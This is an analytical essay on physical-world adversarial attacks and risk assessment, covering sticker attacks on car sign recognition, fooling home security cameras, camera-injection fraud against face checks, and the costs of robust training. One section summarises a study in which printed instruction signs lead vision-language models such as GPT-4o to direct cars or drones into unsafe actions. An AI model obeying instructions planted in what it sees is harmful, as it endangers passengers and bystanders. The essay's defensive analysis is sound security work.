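Later cars did much better in a larger test. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues borrowed or rented four popular cars from 2023 and 2024. They used three published methods to prepare stickers on publicly available vision models, then put the stickers on stop signs and 25 mph signs to keep the cars from recognising the signs. Of 30 combinations of sticker, sign and car, 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the methods.

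The two combinations that succeeded did so in all three runs, and both hid the stop sign from the same car model. An attacker can buy or rent that model and test the attack first, as with Cylance's software, so the 6.67% average far understates the risk to its owners. Three runs are too few to show that the stickers always work, though. The team also drove at 5 mph on a car park roof in sunshine, and a faster car would have less time to see the sign.

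Wang and colleagues estimated that their results apply to at least a third of US cars with sign recognition sold in 2023. That estimate looks too high, because they counted all the sales of five brands after testing one model from each of four.

### A home camera and a picture of a dog

In *AI'll Be Watching You* (2024), Tracey, Schulz and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer studied inexpensive security cameras made by Wyze. A model on the camera detects people, and the owner gets an alert if the model's confidence that a person is present is above 0.5. The researchers used software flaws to gain full control of their own cameras. They then extracted the model, so they could run it on any picture and read its confidence.

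With that control they also suppressed alerts by adjusting the camera's confidence thresholds, and swapped labels so that the camera reported a person as a package. As with the gamepad, someone who can do this doesn't need to fool the model.

The researchers then looked for pictures that would confuse the model when held up in front of a person. With a large printed photograph of a car, the model detected a vehicle but no person. When the researchers digitally covered the car in the same image, the model detected the person with a confidence of 0.82. A photograph of a dog lowered the confidence from 0.81 to 0.45, just below the alert threshold.

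An attacker can hold up a photograph without access to the camera, but the study is weak evidence about how an untouched camera would respond. The researchers got their confidence scores by switching on extra logging in a camera they controlled, and they gave no success rate for an untouched one. The effect also changed with small differences in distance and angle, and they concluded that the pictures weren't viable for realistic attacks. SC Media's *AI trickery* (2024) reported that the researchers considered the work too impractical to threaten owners.

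Software updates did not reliably block even attacks from the inside. Wyze fixed one of the flaws in January 2024, but the researchers found it again in a new model that went on sale in March, and Wyze had to fix it a second time.

According to the talk's abstract, quoted by tl;dr sec, older cameras sent an alert about any movement, so an intruder had to avoid moving. With a camera that sends alerts only when it detects a person, the intruder only has to avoid looking human. Owners can limit the harm by recording all movement and using the model only to choose which recordings trigger an immediate alert. They might still learn of a burglary too late to stop it, but they would have footage of it.

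### Signs that give instructions

Some newer experimental vehicles use vision-language models, which take images and text as input and output text. Such a model can describe an unusual scene and suggest what to do. It can also read text in the scene, so an attacker can place a written message where the vehicle's camera will see it.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested this with signs bearing short instructions. The model usually read the words correctly, but it erred by obeying them. In their threat model, the attacker can't touch the vehicle or break into its software, and only shows a sign to its camera. To prepare the attack, however, the attacker must be able to query the model and must know the developer's standing instructions to it, which the researchers assumed would be in product documents or leak out. One of the two models they tested was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which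 anyone could pay to query.

The researchers used another language model to suggest wordings, then a search program to adjust the colours, and both steps mattered. In one street scene, the model stopped for pedestrians despite a sign reading "Proceed", but drove on after a slight change to the sign's colours. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so bystanders might not understand what a sign was for.

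News reports quoted several high success rates from this study, but those rates came from quite different settings. The table shows the GPT-4o results next to those from tests on production cars.

| Setting | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated images | A drone chooses a roof for an emergency landing | 72.8% chose the unsafe roof |
| Simulated flight | The drone lands while the view keeps changing | 92% landed on the unsafe roof |
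| Photographs of real streets, with a sign added by software | The model answers questions from DriveLM, a research driving system | 81.8% gave the attacker's answer |
| Miniature car | Printed sign on or beside an obstacle | 87.8% and 92.5% told the car to go on |
| Production car, 2018 software | Stickers on a closed road | Worked in one layout, no rate given |
| Four production cars, 2023–24 | Stickers on traffic signs | 2 of 30 combinations worked |

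For the first drone test, The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* gave 68.1%, slightly below the figure in the paper. No car moved in the DriveLM test. The rates for the miniature car also seem to count the model's decisions about photographs from the car's camera rather than collisions.

The second model, InternVL, was harder to control. On street photographs that the researchers hadn't used to design the signs, it gave the attacker's answer 51% of the time with a sign present and 33% of the time without one, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. For GPT-4o, the rate rose from 2% to 82%. An assessor should subtract the model's ordinary error rate when estimating the effect of an attack.

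Readable words seem more likely than calculated patterns to still work once printed. In NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, changes to the pixels of a red traffic light made a vision-language model answer "go" instead of "stop". NVIDIA had complete access to that model and still thought patches made this way were unlikely to work as physical stickers, because the placement and light would have to be exactly right. More elaborate patches may work better, and *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) still calls printed patches a major concern.

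The CHAI study did not test any production cars. *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) quotes a source at a self-driving company who said that no production car had yet relied on a vision-language model alone for control. Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems, told Ismail that such an attack would matter only to a car that relied entirely on such a model. Mobileye has an interest in saying this because it sells a system with several separate checks, but the argument is sound if those checks really are separate.

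### Estimating each route separately

Before treating a misreading as less of a risk because the attacker needs access, an assessor should check whether someone could cause the same misreading through the sensor's ordinary view. If so, the assessor should estimate the risk of each route separately. Attacks from the street are often less reliable than attacks by someone who controls the device, but far more people are in a position to try them.

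Suppose that 0.5% of the burglars who approach a house can take over its camera, and that this always hides them. If every burglar could hold up a printed picture that hid them 5% of the time, the chance of staying hidden that way would be ten times as high. An assessor who considered only camera takeovers would miss most of the risk. But a failed attempt alerts the owner, so few burglars would rely on a picture that fails 19 times out of 20. The estimate should therefore also account for how many would try it.

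An attacker usually loses much less from a failed attempt on a road, because a sticker stays in place and every passing car is another attempt. If the sticker misleads one car in 1,000, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it misleads at least one of the next 1,000 cars is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. That may be enough for a vandal who doesn't care which car is misled. But someone who wants to harm a particular passenger needs the sticker to work on one car at one moment, so one this unreliable would be nearly useless to them.

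### Controls with and without a driver

Other sensors can contradict a fooled camera. Mobileye describes a majority vote on whether to brake, in which the system follows the camera and radar when they agree and otherwise uses lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to break the tie. If each sensor is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. An attacker who makes the camera wrong every time raises that to about 2%, because the majority is then wrong whenever either of the other two sensors is. The vote still prevents 98% of the camera's errors from deciding the outcome, but the system is wrong about 67 times as often as it would be without the attack.

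A vote like this helps only when every sensor can detect the feature in question. Radar can detect a lorry, but not the writing on a sign or paint on the road. Tencent Keen Security Lab found that the Tesla's lane decisions relied on cameras alone, although the car also had radar and ultrasonic sensors. When sensors disagree in a car with a driver, the car can alert the driver to take over. A driverless car has to resolve the disagreement itself, and if it always stops when its sensors disagree, an attacker can stop it by making them disagree.

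Emergency braking is most useful when it doesn't depend on the model that the attacker has fooled. Ismail points out that a self-driving car that misses a stop sign will still brake when it senses cross traffic. In the CHAI study, GPT-4o's output included a warning that a miniature car might hit something if it moved forward, but still directed the car to proceed because the sign suggested this was safe. A separate brake could have stopped the car despite that instruction.

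But emergency braking acts only when something is already in the way. It doesn't keep a car out of the wrong lane, and it can't slow the vehicle coming the other way. A driver who notices the mistake earlier can steer back. Without a driver, the car also needs an independent check on its planned route, such as a rule against entering a lane for oncoming traffic. The Tencent researchers recommended something similar, arguing that if the car had recognised the oncoming lane, it could have ignored the false line leading into it.

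In its reply, Tesla relied on driver supervision, which a driverless car doesn't have. A remote operator could replace part of it, but only if they happened to be watching or the car alerted them. A fooled model may not trigger an alert, because it detects nothing wrong. Assessors who accepted Tesla's reply for a supervised car therefore have to redo the assessment if a robotaxi uses the same lane recogniser.

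Checks across time can work for or against an attacker. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might recognise it. To plant a false sign, it has to work only once. If an attack works with probability *p* at each of *n* independent moments, then

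P(sign stays hidden) = *p*ⁿ, and P(false sign is accepted) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an attack has an 80% chance of fooling the sign reader at each of 10 independent moments, the chance of hiding a real sign throughout is 11%, while a false sign is almost certain to be read at least once. The true gap is probably smaller, because successive pictures look alike and so the moments aren't independent. In a car that only displays the speed limit, the driver can ignore a false 80 on a residential street. A driverless car that obeys its sign reader might speed up, so it should accept a sign only if it persists over many pictures and agrees with the car's map.

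Checks over longer periods help with both kinds of attack. Mobileye told Ismail that its cars share information about the road, so a car would give less weight to a new sign that other vehicles had not followed. This works best on busy roads and against signs that stay up. It helps less against someone who holds up a sign for one car and then leaves, an attack that Burbano and colleagues included in their threat model.

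A self-driving car can't ignore unfamiliar signs either, because some are real signs put up for roadworks or accidents. Burbano and colleagues note that self-driving cars already struggle with road workers who direct traffic by holding up signs. Requiring proof of who put up each sign would work in a private warehouse, but a city street has no fixed list of people with the right to stop a car.

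## Identity checks carried out on the attacker's own phone

Banks, payment companies and government offices let people open or recover an account remotely by showing their face to a phone app. An impostor controls the phone, including the camera that is meant to expose them, whereas someone who puts a sticker on a road has no control over the car's camera.

### Where a false picture can enter

A typical check has five steps:

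1. The phone's camera films the user.
2. The operating system passes the pictures to the app.
3. A liveness test judges whether a live person is present, often by asking the user to nod, blink or open their mouth.
4. A face matcher compares a picture with a reference, such as the photograph on an identity card.
5. The organisation's server accepts or refuses the user.

The matcher works much like the one in Windows Hello. If *f* is the network that turns a face into numbers, the system reports a match when

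distance(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) < *t*

where *x* is the new picture, *y* is the reference and *t* is a limit that the developer sets.

At step 1, an attacker can hold a printed photograph, a mask or a screen in front of the lens. At step 2, they can replace the camera's pictures with their own, which is called input injection. If the liveness test or the matcher runs on the phone, they may also be able to change its result before the phone sends it to the server. Developers often buy the liveness test and the matcher as ready-made software. Wang, Luo and Lau (2023), in *The Living Dead*, studied 18 such products for Android phones and described attacks that use no deepfakes, so detecting realistic fakes solves only part of the problem.

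### An assumption that fails when the attacker owns the phone

In *Invisible Mask*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2018) hid small infrared lamps under the peak of a cap. People can't see the light, but many cameras record it, so it changes how the wearer's face looks in the picture.

An attacker who can edit a picture freely looks for a pixel-by-pixel change *r* that brings *f*(*x* + *r*) close enough to *f*(*y*). A lamp can't set individual pixels, so Zhou and colleagues' software chose only the position, size and strength of a few spots of light. It found a usable combination in more than 70% of impersonation attempts on a large collection of photographs. People wearing the cap would probably succeed less often than this computer search did.

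The researchers accepted this handicap because they assumed the attacker had not tampered with the device. A pixel-exact change, they wrote, "cannot be input to the device without compromising its integrity". The assumption is fair for a street camera or a border gate, and it also suits their example of a student who has a few minutes alone with somebody else's laptop in a library.

The assumption that access is hard to get fails when the attacker owns the phone. They can modify it without theft or a break-in, and they can take as long as they like. For the price of a phone, they get the access needed both to prepare the attack and to deliver it.

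An attacker who can inject any picture rarely needs a pixel-exact change to fool the matcher, because a picture of the victim's real face is enough, as it was with CyberArk's false camera. But an attacker who has only a still photograph must animate it to pass the liveness test. If the test accepts the animation as a live person, it has misclassified an adversarial input. A better liveness test might reject the animation, and pixel-exact changes could then become useful again, since the attacker can inject those too.

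The organisation cannot use the hatchway argument as an excuse here, because the attacker is the administrator of their own phone but has no rights over a tax office's server or a victim's bank account. The security boundary lies between the phone and the server. Since the attacker already controls the phone, the chance of access in the working formula is close to 1. That access alone allows no harm, so nearly everything the attacker gains comes from passing the check.

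### What somebody else's face costs

The attacker still needs the victim's photograph and usually some personal data, such as a name and identity number. Zhou and colleagues assumed that an attacker could download a picture from a social network or take one secretly. Chinese reporters and courts have documented an easier method, buying face images and identity data together.

Yan, Yan and Chen (2020), in *谁在出卖我们的人脸信息？* ("Who is selling our face data?"), reported that a seller offered them 20,000 sets of face data at half a yuan each, about seven US cents. Sellers also offered tools for animating the photographs. In Xinhua's *多地现“变脸”诈骗案* (2022), a report on face-changing fraud, a suspect said a finished animation cost 2 to 10 yuan. Police in the city of Hefei had arrested his group the year before and found more than ten gigabytes of face data, sorted into folders.

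Faces that match particular identity numbers cost more. According to BTW Media's *How criminals used AI face apps to swindle users*, one defendant in a Guangzhou case bought them for 15 to 20 yuan, and others paid his group 50 to 100 yuan for each. Even 100 yuan is trivial to someone with a valuable target. Some pictures are free. Procuratorate Daily (2026), the Chinese prosecutors' newspaper, reported that two photo services working with a half marathon in Shanghai held many pictures of runners' faces and bib numbers. The services deleted more than 600,000 race photographs after prosecutors intervened.

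If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *q*, each accepted identity costs the attacker *c*/*q* on average. For example, if one attempt in 20 succeeds, an accepted identity costs 210 yuan when the attacker uses bulk data at half a yuan and a 10-yuan animation. Replacing the bulk data with a 100-yuan photograph of a chosen person raises the cost to 2,200 yuan.

The man in OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025) would have made a profit at the lower figure and a loss at the higher one. He bought data on 1.95 million people, got into 23 accounts on a financial platform and stole 15,996 yuan, or about 700 per account. A court sentenced him to four and a half years in prison. Dividing 23 by 1.95 million would not give his success rate, because he may have tried only a tiny share of the people on his list.

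### The tax fraud and its 77 million dollars

A false identity can be worth far more than 700 yuan if it lets someone set up a company. Raff and colleagues include a Chinese tax fraud among their real-world cases and say the attackers obtained $77 million by invoicing the government. AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023), an entry credited to a team at the payments company Ant Group, gives the same sum but says two people collected it from supposed clients.

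Unlike other accounts, those closest to the investigation describe the money as the value of the fake invoices. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* relays a report from the state-owned Xinhua Daily Telegraph, which quoted a suspect and relied on prosecutors in Shanghai's Hongkou district, who valued the invoices at 500 million yuan ($76.2 million). Zhu, in *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou*, and CUHK's *Hitting back at hack attacks* (2023) also describe the figure this way.

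A Chinese tax invoice records a sale, and a company that buys a false one can claim an expense it never had. The invoices' face value of 500 million yuan therefore differs from both the sellers' earnings and the state's loss. The South China Morning Post reported that the group made "millions of yuan". For illustration, a 1% fee would have brought in 5 million yuan. If every client had used the invoices to escape a 25% tax on the full amount, the state would have lost 125 million yuan. Even on that rather extreme assumption, an assessor who entered 500 million as the harm would overstate it by a factor of four.

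The method is better documented than the loss. The group bought high-definition portraits and identity details on a black market, for as little as $4.50 a person, according to TechNadu. It then used an app to make the faces nod, shake, blink and open their mouths. "We used a special mobile phone to hijack its camera," the suspect said. The camera didn't start during the check, and the tax platform received the prepared video instead. Prompt Risk DB's *Camera hijack attack on facial recognition system* adds that the attackers had bought cheap customised phones, so they didn't need to modify the devices themselves.

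AVID files the case under "Adversarial Example". That label fits the liveness test, which classified an animation as a live person, but not the matcher, which was shown the right face.

Yuan (2021), in *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件*, reported on a press conference the prosecutors held later that year. According to Yuan, the people who defeated the face check did so for the people who issued the invoices. They had used the same method to help others get past checks in apps for government services, security, payments and shopping. They were convicted of infringing citizens' personal information. Zhu reports that two people received prison sentences and fines of up to 70,000 yuan.

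If the invoice sellers could hire someone to pass the check, they needed no technical skill themselves. An assessor should then ask how many criminals could pay for such an attack, since far more could pay for one than could build one. The prosecutors' figures don't include failed attempts, so the case gives no success rate. The fraud began in 2018 and went on for about two years.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

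Recent court cases suggest that the method still works. OECD's *AI Deepfake Technology Used in Bank Fraud Scheme in China* (2026) describes a university student in Changsha who bought face-forgery tools online and worked with fraud and money-laundering groups. His videos passed the face checks of payment platforms, and the groups stole more than 50,000 yuan. The OECD's incident summaries are machine-written, so the details may be unreliable. Court cases also leave out attackers who failed or weren't caught.

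In December 2025, MITRE added an attack on banks' remote customer checks to its catalogue. According to SecurityBrief's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025), the attack came from the red team at iProov, a biometrics company. The team, which attacks systems to test them, used widely available face-swapping and virtual-camera software to pass a check under a false identity in a test environment. Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* reports that iProov describes the listing as recognition that the danger now extends beyond objects shown to the camera.

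This is good evidence that injection is possible with ordinary tools, but poor evidence of how often it succeeds. iProov has a commercial interest in the threat, and a listing in the catalogue doesn't mean that anyone repeated the test. Identity companies' counts of blocked attacks should be treated with at least as much caution, because each company decides what counts as an attack, sees only its own customers and can't count the attacks it missed.

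Consumer associations have less to gain from a frightening result, but their tests can measure a different attack. *Smart Locks' Facial Recognition Vulnerabilities Exposed in China* (OECD, 2026) reports that associations in Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei tested 30 smart lock models and opened three with photographs. The failure rate among face-recognition locks may be higher than 10%, since some of the 30 may have had no face recognition. The testers showed the photographs to an unmodified camera, and a phone app could reject every printed photograph but still accept an injected video.

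A useful report on an injection test would include how many fakes the system accepted, how many honest users it refused, and how many attempts and tools the testers used. The test needs many attempts, because a system that accepts one fake in 100 would still block 300 independent attempts in a row about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). At that acceptance rate, a bank that faced 10,000 attempts a year would open about 100 false accounts. If all 300 attempts used the same face-swapping tool, the result would also be weak evidence of how the system handles other tools.

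### Which controls still work on the attacker's phone

The answer often depends on whether the impostor is opening a new account or trying to enter one that the victim already has.

| Control | New account in the victim's name | Victim's existing account | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that phone and app are unmodified | Hinders injection | Hinders injection | Some older or customised phones fail |
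| Account bound to a registered phone | No help | Strong, if recovery is strong | Trouble after losing a phone |
| Limits on attempts | Slow the attacker down | Protect each victim somewhat | Lockouts after bad pictures |
| Second factor independent of the face | Helps if it predates the application | Strong | Something else to carry or remember |
| In-person enrolment | Strong | Strong, if recovery is also in person | Travel and waiting |
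| Delayed or capped payments | Limit the harm | Limit the harm if the victim hears in time | Urgent payments wait |

Attestation, or proof that a phone is unmodified, relies on protected hardware that the owner can't easily alter. The server sends a random number, the hardware signs it together with a statement about the phone's software, and the server checks the signature. An attacker can't reuse a recorded answer because the number changes every time.

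Attestation can force the attacker to go through the phone's camera, where Zhou and colleagues' assumption holds again. The attacker can still film a screen, but the liveness test may then detect the screen. A security flaw may still let a modified phone pass as a sound one, and attestation may miss replaced camera hardware if the software is untouched.

Honest people also fail attestation. Suppose 100,000 people apply, 100 of them are impostors, and 2% of honest applicants have phones that can't pass. Even if every impostor fails, 1,998 of the 2,098 failures, or 95%, come from honest applicants. Sending applicants who fail to another kind of check makes more sense than refusing them. But that check must be at least as strong, because impostors will deliberately fail attestation to reach a weaker one.

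Raff and colleagues suggest accepting only pre-registered devices for voice checks, and the same idea works for faces. In a theft from an existing account, the check would reject the attacker's phone because it isn't the registered one. In the tax fraud, however, the group could have registered its own phone, and the restriction would then have protected the false identity.

Binding also depends on what happens when someone loses a phone. If a face check is enough to register a new one, an impostor who can fool the check only has to claim that the old phone was lost. Biometric Update's *China's Supreme Court releases facial recognition violation cases in crackdown* describes two men who attacked account recovery. One, named Xu, bought about 130 people's face images and software for bypassing face checks, and used the software to unblock gaming accounts. The other used Xu's software to help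 people regain access to blocked social-media accounts.

Limits on attempts per person are less effective against someone like Xu, who can move on to the next face. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, an attacker with 130 faces and three tries per face will succeed about 18 or 19 times on average (130 × (1 − 0.95³)). A limit of one try reduces that to six or seven. But if honest users fail one attempt in ten, a one-try limit locks out 10% of them, compared with 0.1% under a three-try limit, assuming their failures are independent. Limiting how many people can enrol from one phone is probably a better trade-off, though it inconveniences families who share a phone and needs attestation to stop an attacker from making one phone look like many.

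A second factor has to be independent of both the face and the phone. Raff and colleagues suggest fingerprints, but these are a poor choice here if the phone does the matching, because the attacker's phone has the attacker's own fingerprint enrolled and will report a match. A fingerprint would help only if the organisation held the victim's print on record and controlled the reader. Photographs can also reveal fingerprints, according to Xinhua's *Beware! Waving your hands in pictures may result in fingerprint theft* (2019), in which experts advised combining biometrics with other kinds of proof.

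A code sent by text message confirms nothing if an impostor has used the victim's face to get the SIM card that receives it. Impostors used the animations in Xinhua's 2022 report to register SIM cards as well as payment accounts. The code is more useful when it goes to a number that the victim has had for years.

Raff and colleagues consider in-person registration an even better defence against the tax fraud. An official would check the person's identity once and issue a cryptographic key, which the person would use to sign later requests. This works on any phone because an impostor's phone doesn't hold the key. Getting to an office is hard for people who live far away or can't easily travel, so a tax authority might require in-person registration only for people registering a company that can issue invoices. This wouldn't stop someone from accepting a fee to register a shell company in their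 own name.

Delays and caps work even if the phone sends false data, because the organisation applies them on its own systems. A one-day delay on transfers from a newly registered phone helps if the bank also warns the customer through an older phone number or address. A delay would have done little about the tax fraud, because the people whose faces the group used had no reason to expect an invoice or a payment. A cap suits that case better. If a new company could issue only 100,000 yuan of invoices a month, a group would need about 208 companies to reach 500 million in two years. Honest new businesses with large early orders would have to ask an official for a higher limit and show why they need it.

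## Putting a figure on the risk that remains

After adding controls of this kind, an organisation still has to decide whether to use a robust model as well. The three-factor formula gives the expected loss from misreadings, but a robust model also causes ongoing losses, because it usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues compare the two losses in a short mathematical model that needs only a small change to include access.

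### When a robust model pays for itself

Suppose a normal model is right about a fraction *A* of ordinary inputs and a robust one about *A* − *z*, so *z* is the accuracy lost. A fraction *p* of all inputs are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs *c*ₙ and a successful attack costs *c*ₐ. If every attack on the normal model succeeds, while the robust model misreads an attack no more often than any other input, the two models cost the same when

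*c*ₙ(1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *c*ₐ*p* = *c*ₙ(1 − *p*)(1 − *A* + *z*) + *c*ₐ*p*(1 − *A* + *z*)

The normal model's expected cost per input is on the left and the robust model's is on the right. Subtracting the ordinary mistakes that both models make, and collecting the attack losses on one side, leaves

*c*ₐ*p*(*A* − *z*) = *c*ₙ(1 − *p*)*z*

The left side is now the attack losses that the robust model prevents, and the right side is the cost of its extra ordinary mistakes. If a successful attack costs *k* times as much as an ordinary mistake, the break-even loss of accuracy is

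*z* = *kpA* / (1 − *p* + *kp*)

Ignoring training costs, a robust model is worth having if it loses less accuracy than this limit. For a normal model with 95% accuracy, attacks making up 1% of inputs, and *k* = 1, the limit is 0.95 percentage points. The robust model must therefore be at least 94.05% accurate, the figure Raff and colleagues give.

Anyone reusing the model should start from this first equation, because the two printed after it seem to contain misprints. The second equation lacks a *z*, and with equal costs it reduces to *pA* = 1, which would require a perfect model that faces only attacks. The third adds the cost of training but has a minus sign where the first equation implies a plus. With the sign corrected, the robust model saves *c*ₐ*pA* − *z*[*c*ₙ(1 − *p*) + *c*ₐ*p*] per input, and these savings have to cover the cost of the extra training.

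Robust training can take a while to pay for itself. Raff and colleagues put the cost of training an ordinary model at between $40 and $100,000, and say robust training can easily need 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing. Suppose ordinary training costs $1,000, robust training costs 100 times as much, and every mistake costs $10, whether or not an attacker caused it. If the robust model in the example above loses 0.5 points of accuracy, it saves 4.5 cents per input and recovers the extra $99,000 after 2.2 million inputs. An organisation that retrains every quarter needs that many inputs each quarter to break even.

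The model also overestimates how well robust training works. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) trained the same image classifier with and without adversarial training on a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories. Adversarial training lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures from 93.07% to 82.60%. It raised accuracy under a strong white-box attack from 2.25% to 51.59%, but the robust version still misclassified nearly half of the attacked pictures.

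With measured success rates in place of the assumed ones, the break-even condition becomes

(1 − *p*)*z* = *kp* × (attack success on the normal model − attack success on the robust model)

Here accuracy falls by 10.47 points and attack success by 49.34 points. With *k* = 1, the robust version is worth using only if attacks make up more than about 17.5% of inputs, whereas the original formula would give a threshold of about 11%. With *k* = 100, the threshold is 0.21%. Few classifiers face attacks on a sixth of their inputs, but one attack in 500 inputs is plausible for a fraud model. One small experiment can't show how much accuracy a robust fraud model would lose, so an organisation would need to measure both accuracy figures on its own data.

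### Adding access to the calculation

In the original model, *p* covers only attacks that reach the classifier. To account for access, we can calculate *p* by multiplying the share of inputs that would be attacks if every attacker had delivery access by the chance that an attacker gets it. If that share is 1% and 5% of attackers get access, *p* falls to 0.05%.

The table shows the largest loss of accuracy, in percentage points, at which a robust model is still worth using. The values come from the original formula, with a normal model that is 95% accurate and a 1% share of would-be attacks.

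| Would-be attacks that get access | An attack costs as much as an ordinary mistake | 10 times as much | 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.95 | 8.7 | 47.7 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.47 | 4.5 |
| 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.47 |

If an attack does no more harm than an ordinary mistake and the chance of access is 5%, a robust model is worth using only if it loses no more than 0.05 points, and hardly any lose that little. If an attack does 100 times as much harm, a robust model can lose up to 4.5 points and still be worth using, even though access is just as rare.

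*k* should count only the harm an attack adds to what access alone allows, because a robust model can't prevent the rest. Suppose a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, but an intruder with the same access could do nine-tenths of that harm anyway. Then *k* is 10, and the limit falls from 4.5 points to 0.47.

An assessor can also count access twice. If the estimate of *p* comes from attacks found among the classifier's actual inputs, those attackers already had access, so multiplying by the chance of access would make the risk look far too small.

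Attackers who get past a barrier may also differ from those it stops. A locked server room is more likely to stop pranksters than to stop a well-funded group with a particular victim in mind. If a barrier stops 95% of attackers but the rest do five times as much harm on average, expected harm falls by only 75%. In the table's example, *k* would rise from 100 to 500 and the limit from 4.5 points to 19.

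Often nobody knows the chance of access to within a factor of ten. It then helps to use the formula to find how high the chance would have to be to change the decision. Suppose the best robust model available loses 3 points of accuracy and an attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. The robust model is worth using if more than about 3.3% of would-be attackers get access. People who disagree about whether the true figure is 10% or 40% can still agree that it is above 3.3%.

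### What access outsiders have

Raff and colleagues describe the share of attacks only in words such as "low" and "medium", based on their own judgement. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) collected some survey evidence on access in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. They asked 271 people who work on AI systems in industry what a third party could reach in one of their projects.

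The most common answer, from 32.8% of respondents, was that outsiders could send inputs and see outputs but couldn't access the model or its training data. Another 25.1% said outsiders had access to none of these, and 7.4% said outsiders could send inputs but not see the results. Outsiders had full white-box access, to both the model and its inputs, in only 4.1% of cases. The figure rises to 34.6% for attacks that don't require access to the model.

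The survey also covered the number of inputs an outsider could send.

| Inputs an outsider may send | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| No limit | 15.6% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

About 24% of these systems would allow enough queries for an attack that needs 1,000, which is roughly the upper end of what NIST reports for recent black-box methods. Grosse and colleagues point out that most published black-box attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, and that few companies set their limit in that range. Most either allow very few queries or don't count them.

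An outsider can already try a black-box attack on roughly a third of the systems in the survey, but would have to break into another quarter first. An average chance of access would therefore describe hardly any real system. An assessor should find out which group a system belongs to, which usually takes one conversation with the people who run it.

The figures have limits as estimates of risk. Respondents described the access they meant to give, and nobody tested whether outsiders could get more. The researchers recruited through their own contacts, LinkedIn and online groups, and more than three-quarters of the respondents' companies were headquartered in Europe or North America. The questionnaire grouped clients with employees rather than with third parties, so a bank whose model assesses its customers' payments might have reported no outside access. Grosse and colleagues say the real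 exposure may be larger.

Attackers with access also may not use it the way researchers imagine. Eykholt and colleagues cite a study that found a few inputs built to fool a working detector for phishing pages. The attackers had blurred or cropped images and misspelled words, and none had used a published attack. An estimate of *p* should include such crude attempts, but adversarial training against tiny calculated changes may do little to stop them.

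### Should an assessor assume that the attacker gets in?

Eykholt and colleagues think researchers assume attackers can do too much. For any published attack, they ask what the attacker needs first, whether a successful attack would point to a larger security problem unrelated to machine learning (such as weak passwords, missing monitoring or a data leak), and whether remedies for that problem already exist. If there is such a problem and it has existing remedies, the organisation should fix it, which also protects everything else the problem exposes.

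Eykholt and colleagues apply the questions to a 2023 study of a hospital system that flags suspicious access to patient records. In the study, a doctor or nurse hides one improper request among other requests, chosen so that the detector flags none of them. The study assumes the attacker knows exactly how the detector works. Eykholt and colleagues object that IT staff run such a detector, so a nurse would have no obvious way to study it, while an IT employee who could study it could also bypass it.

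The hospital study also tested an attacker with partial knowledge, who still had to know about 30% of a week's requests, or 24,749. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe 140 requests. That estimate is probably too low, since one visit can produce many requests, but the true number would have to be more than 100 times higher for the attack to work.

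The argument is weaker for systems that are open by design. Eykholt and colleagues examine four cases from MITRE's catalogue, including the Proofpoint filter and the Chinese tax fraud. They trace only one purely to an ordinary security failure, a misconfigured server at the face-recognition company Clearview AI that exposed source code and credentials. In the other three, they write, the service let people query the model as part of its normal operation. Monitoring might have helped in those cases, but the company could not have blocked this access without shutting down the service.

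People on the other side of the dispute would build and test each layer as if the others had already failed. They can point to past failures. Athalye and colleagues, whom Eykholt and colleagues criticise, showed that most proposed defences against evasion only hid the information attackers use to calculate their changes, and that an attacker who knew about the defence could easily get round it. Designers had trusted these defences because they had tested them only against attackers who didn't adapt. The assumption that an attacker can't get access could fail in the same way, and defenders often wouldn't notice, because a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place.

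Layers can also fail together. An intruder who steals an employee's credentials may be able to get past the login, learn the query limits and read the monitoring rules. A robust model still resists adversarial inputs after all the passwords have leaked, but this doesn't help if the intruder can replace the model.

Both groups of sceptics concede part of this. Eykholt and colleagues accept that a robust model is necessary if the attacker already has a finished adversarial input. Raff and colleagues say that robustness is most likely to be useful where someone has already compromised a company's systems. They recommend that governments, banks and companies that supply models to others make robustness a primary concern. They also expect that if companies improve only their ordinary security, adversarial inputs will eventually become the easiest way in.

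The hatchway argument is that an intruder who is already inside can often do the harm directly. It is compatible with the concession about breaches when the breach gives preparation access only. Someone who copies a model from an exposed server gains no rights over the live system and still has to fool it from outside. A robust model is valuable after that kind of breach, but much less so after one that lets the intruder change the system's decisions directly.

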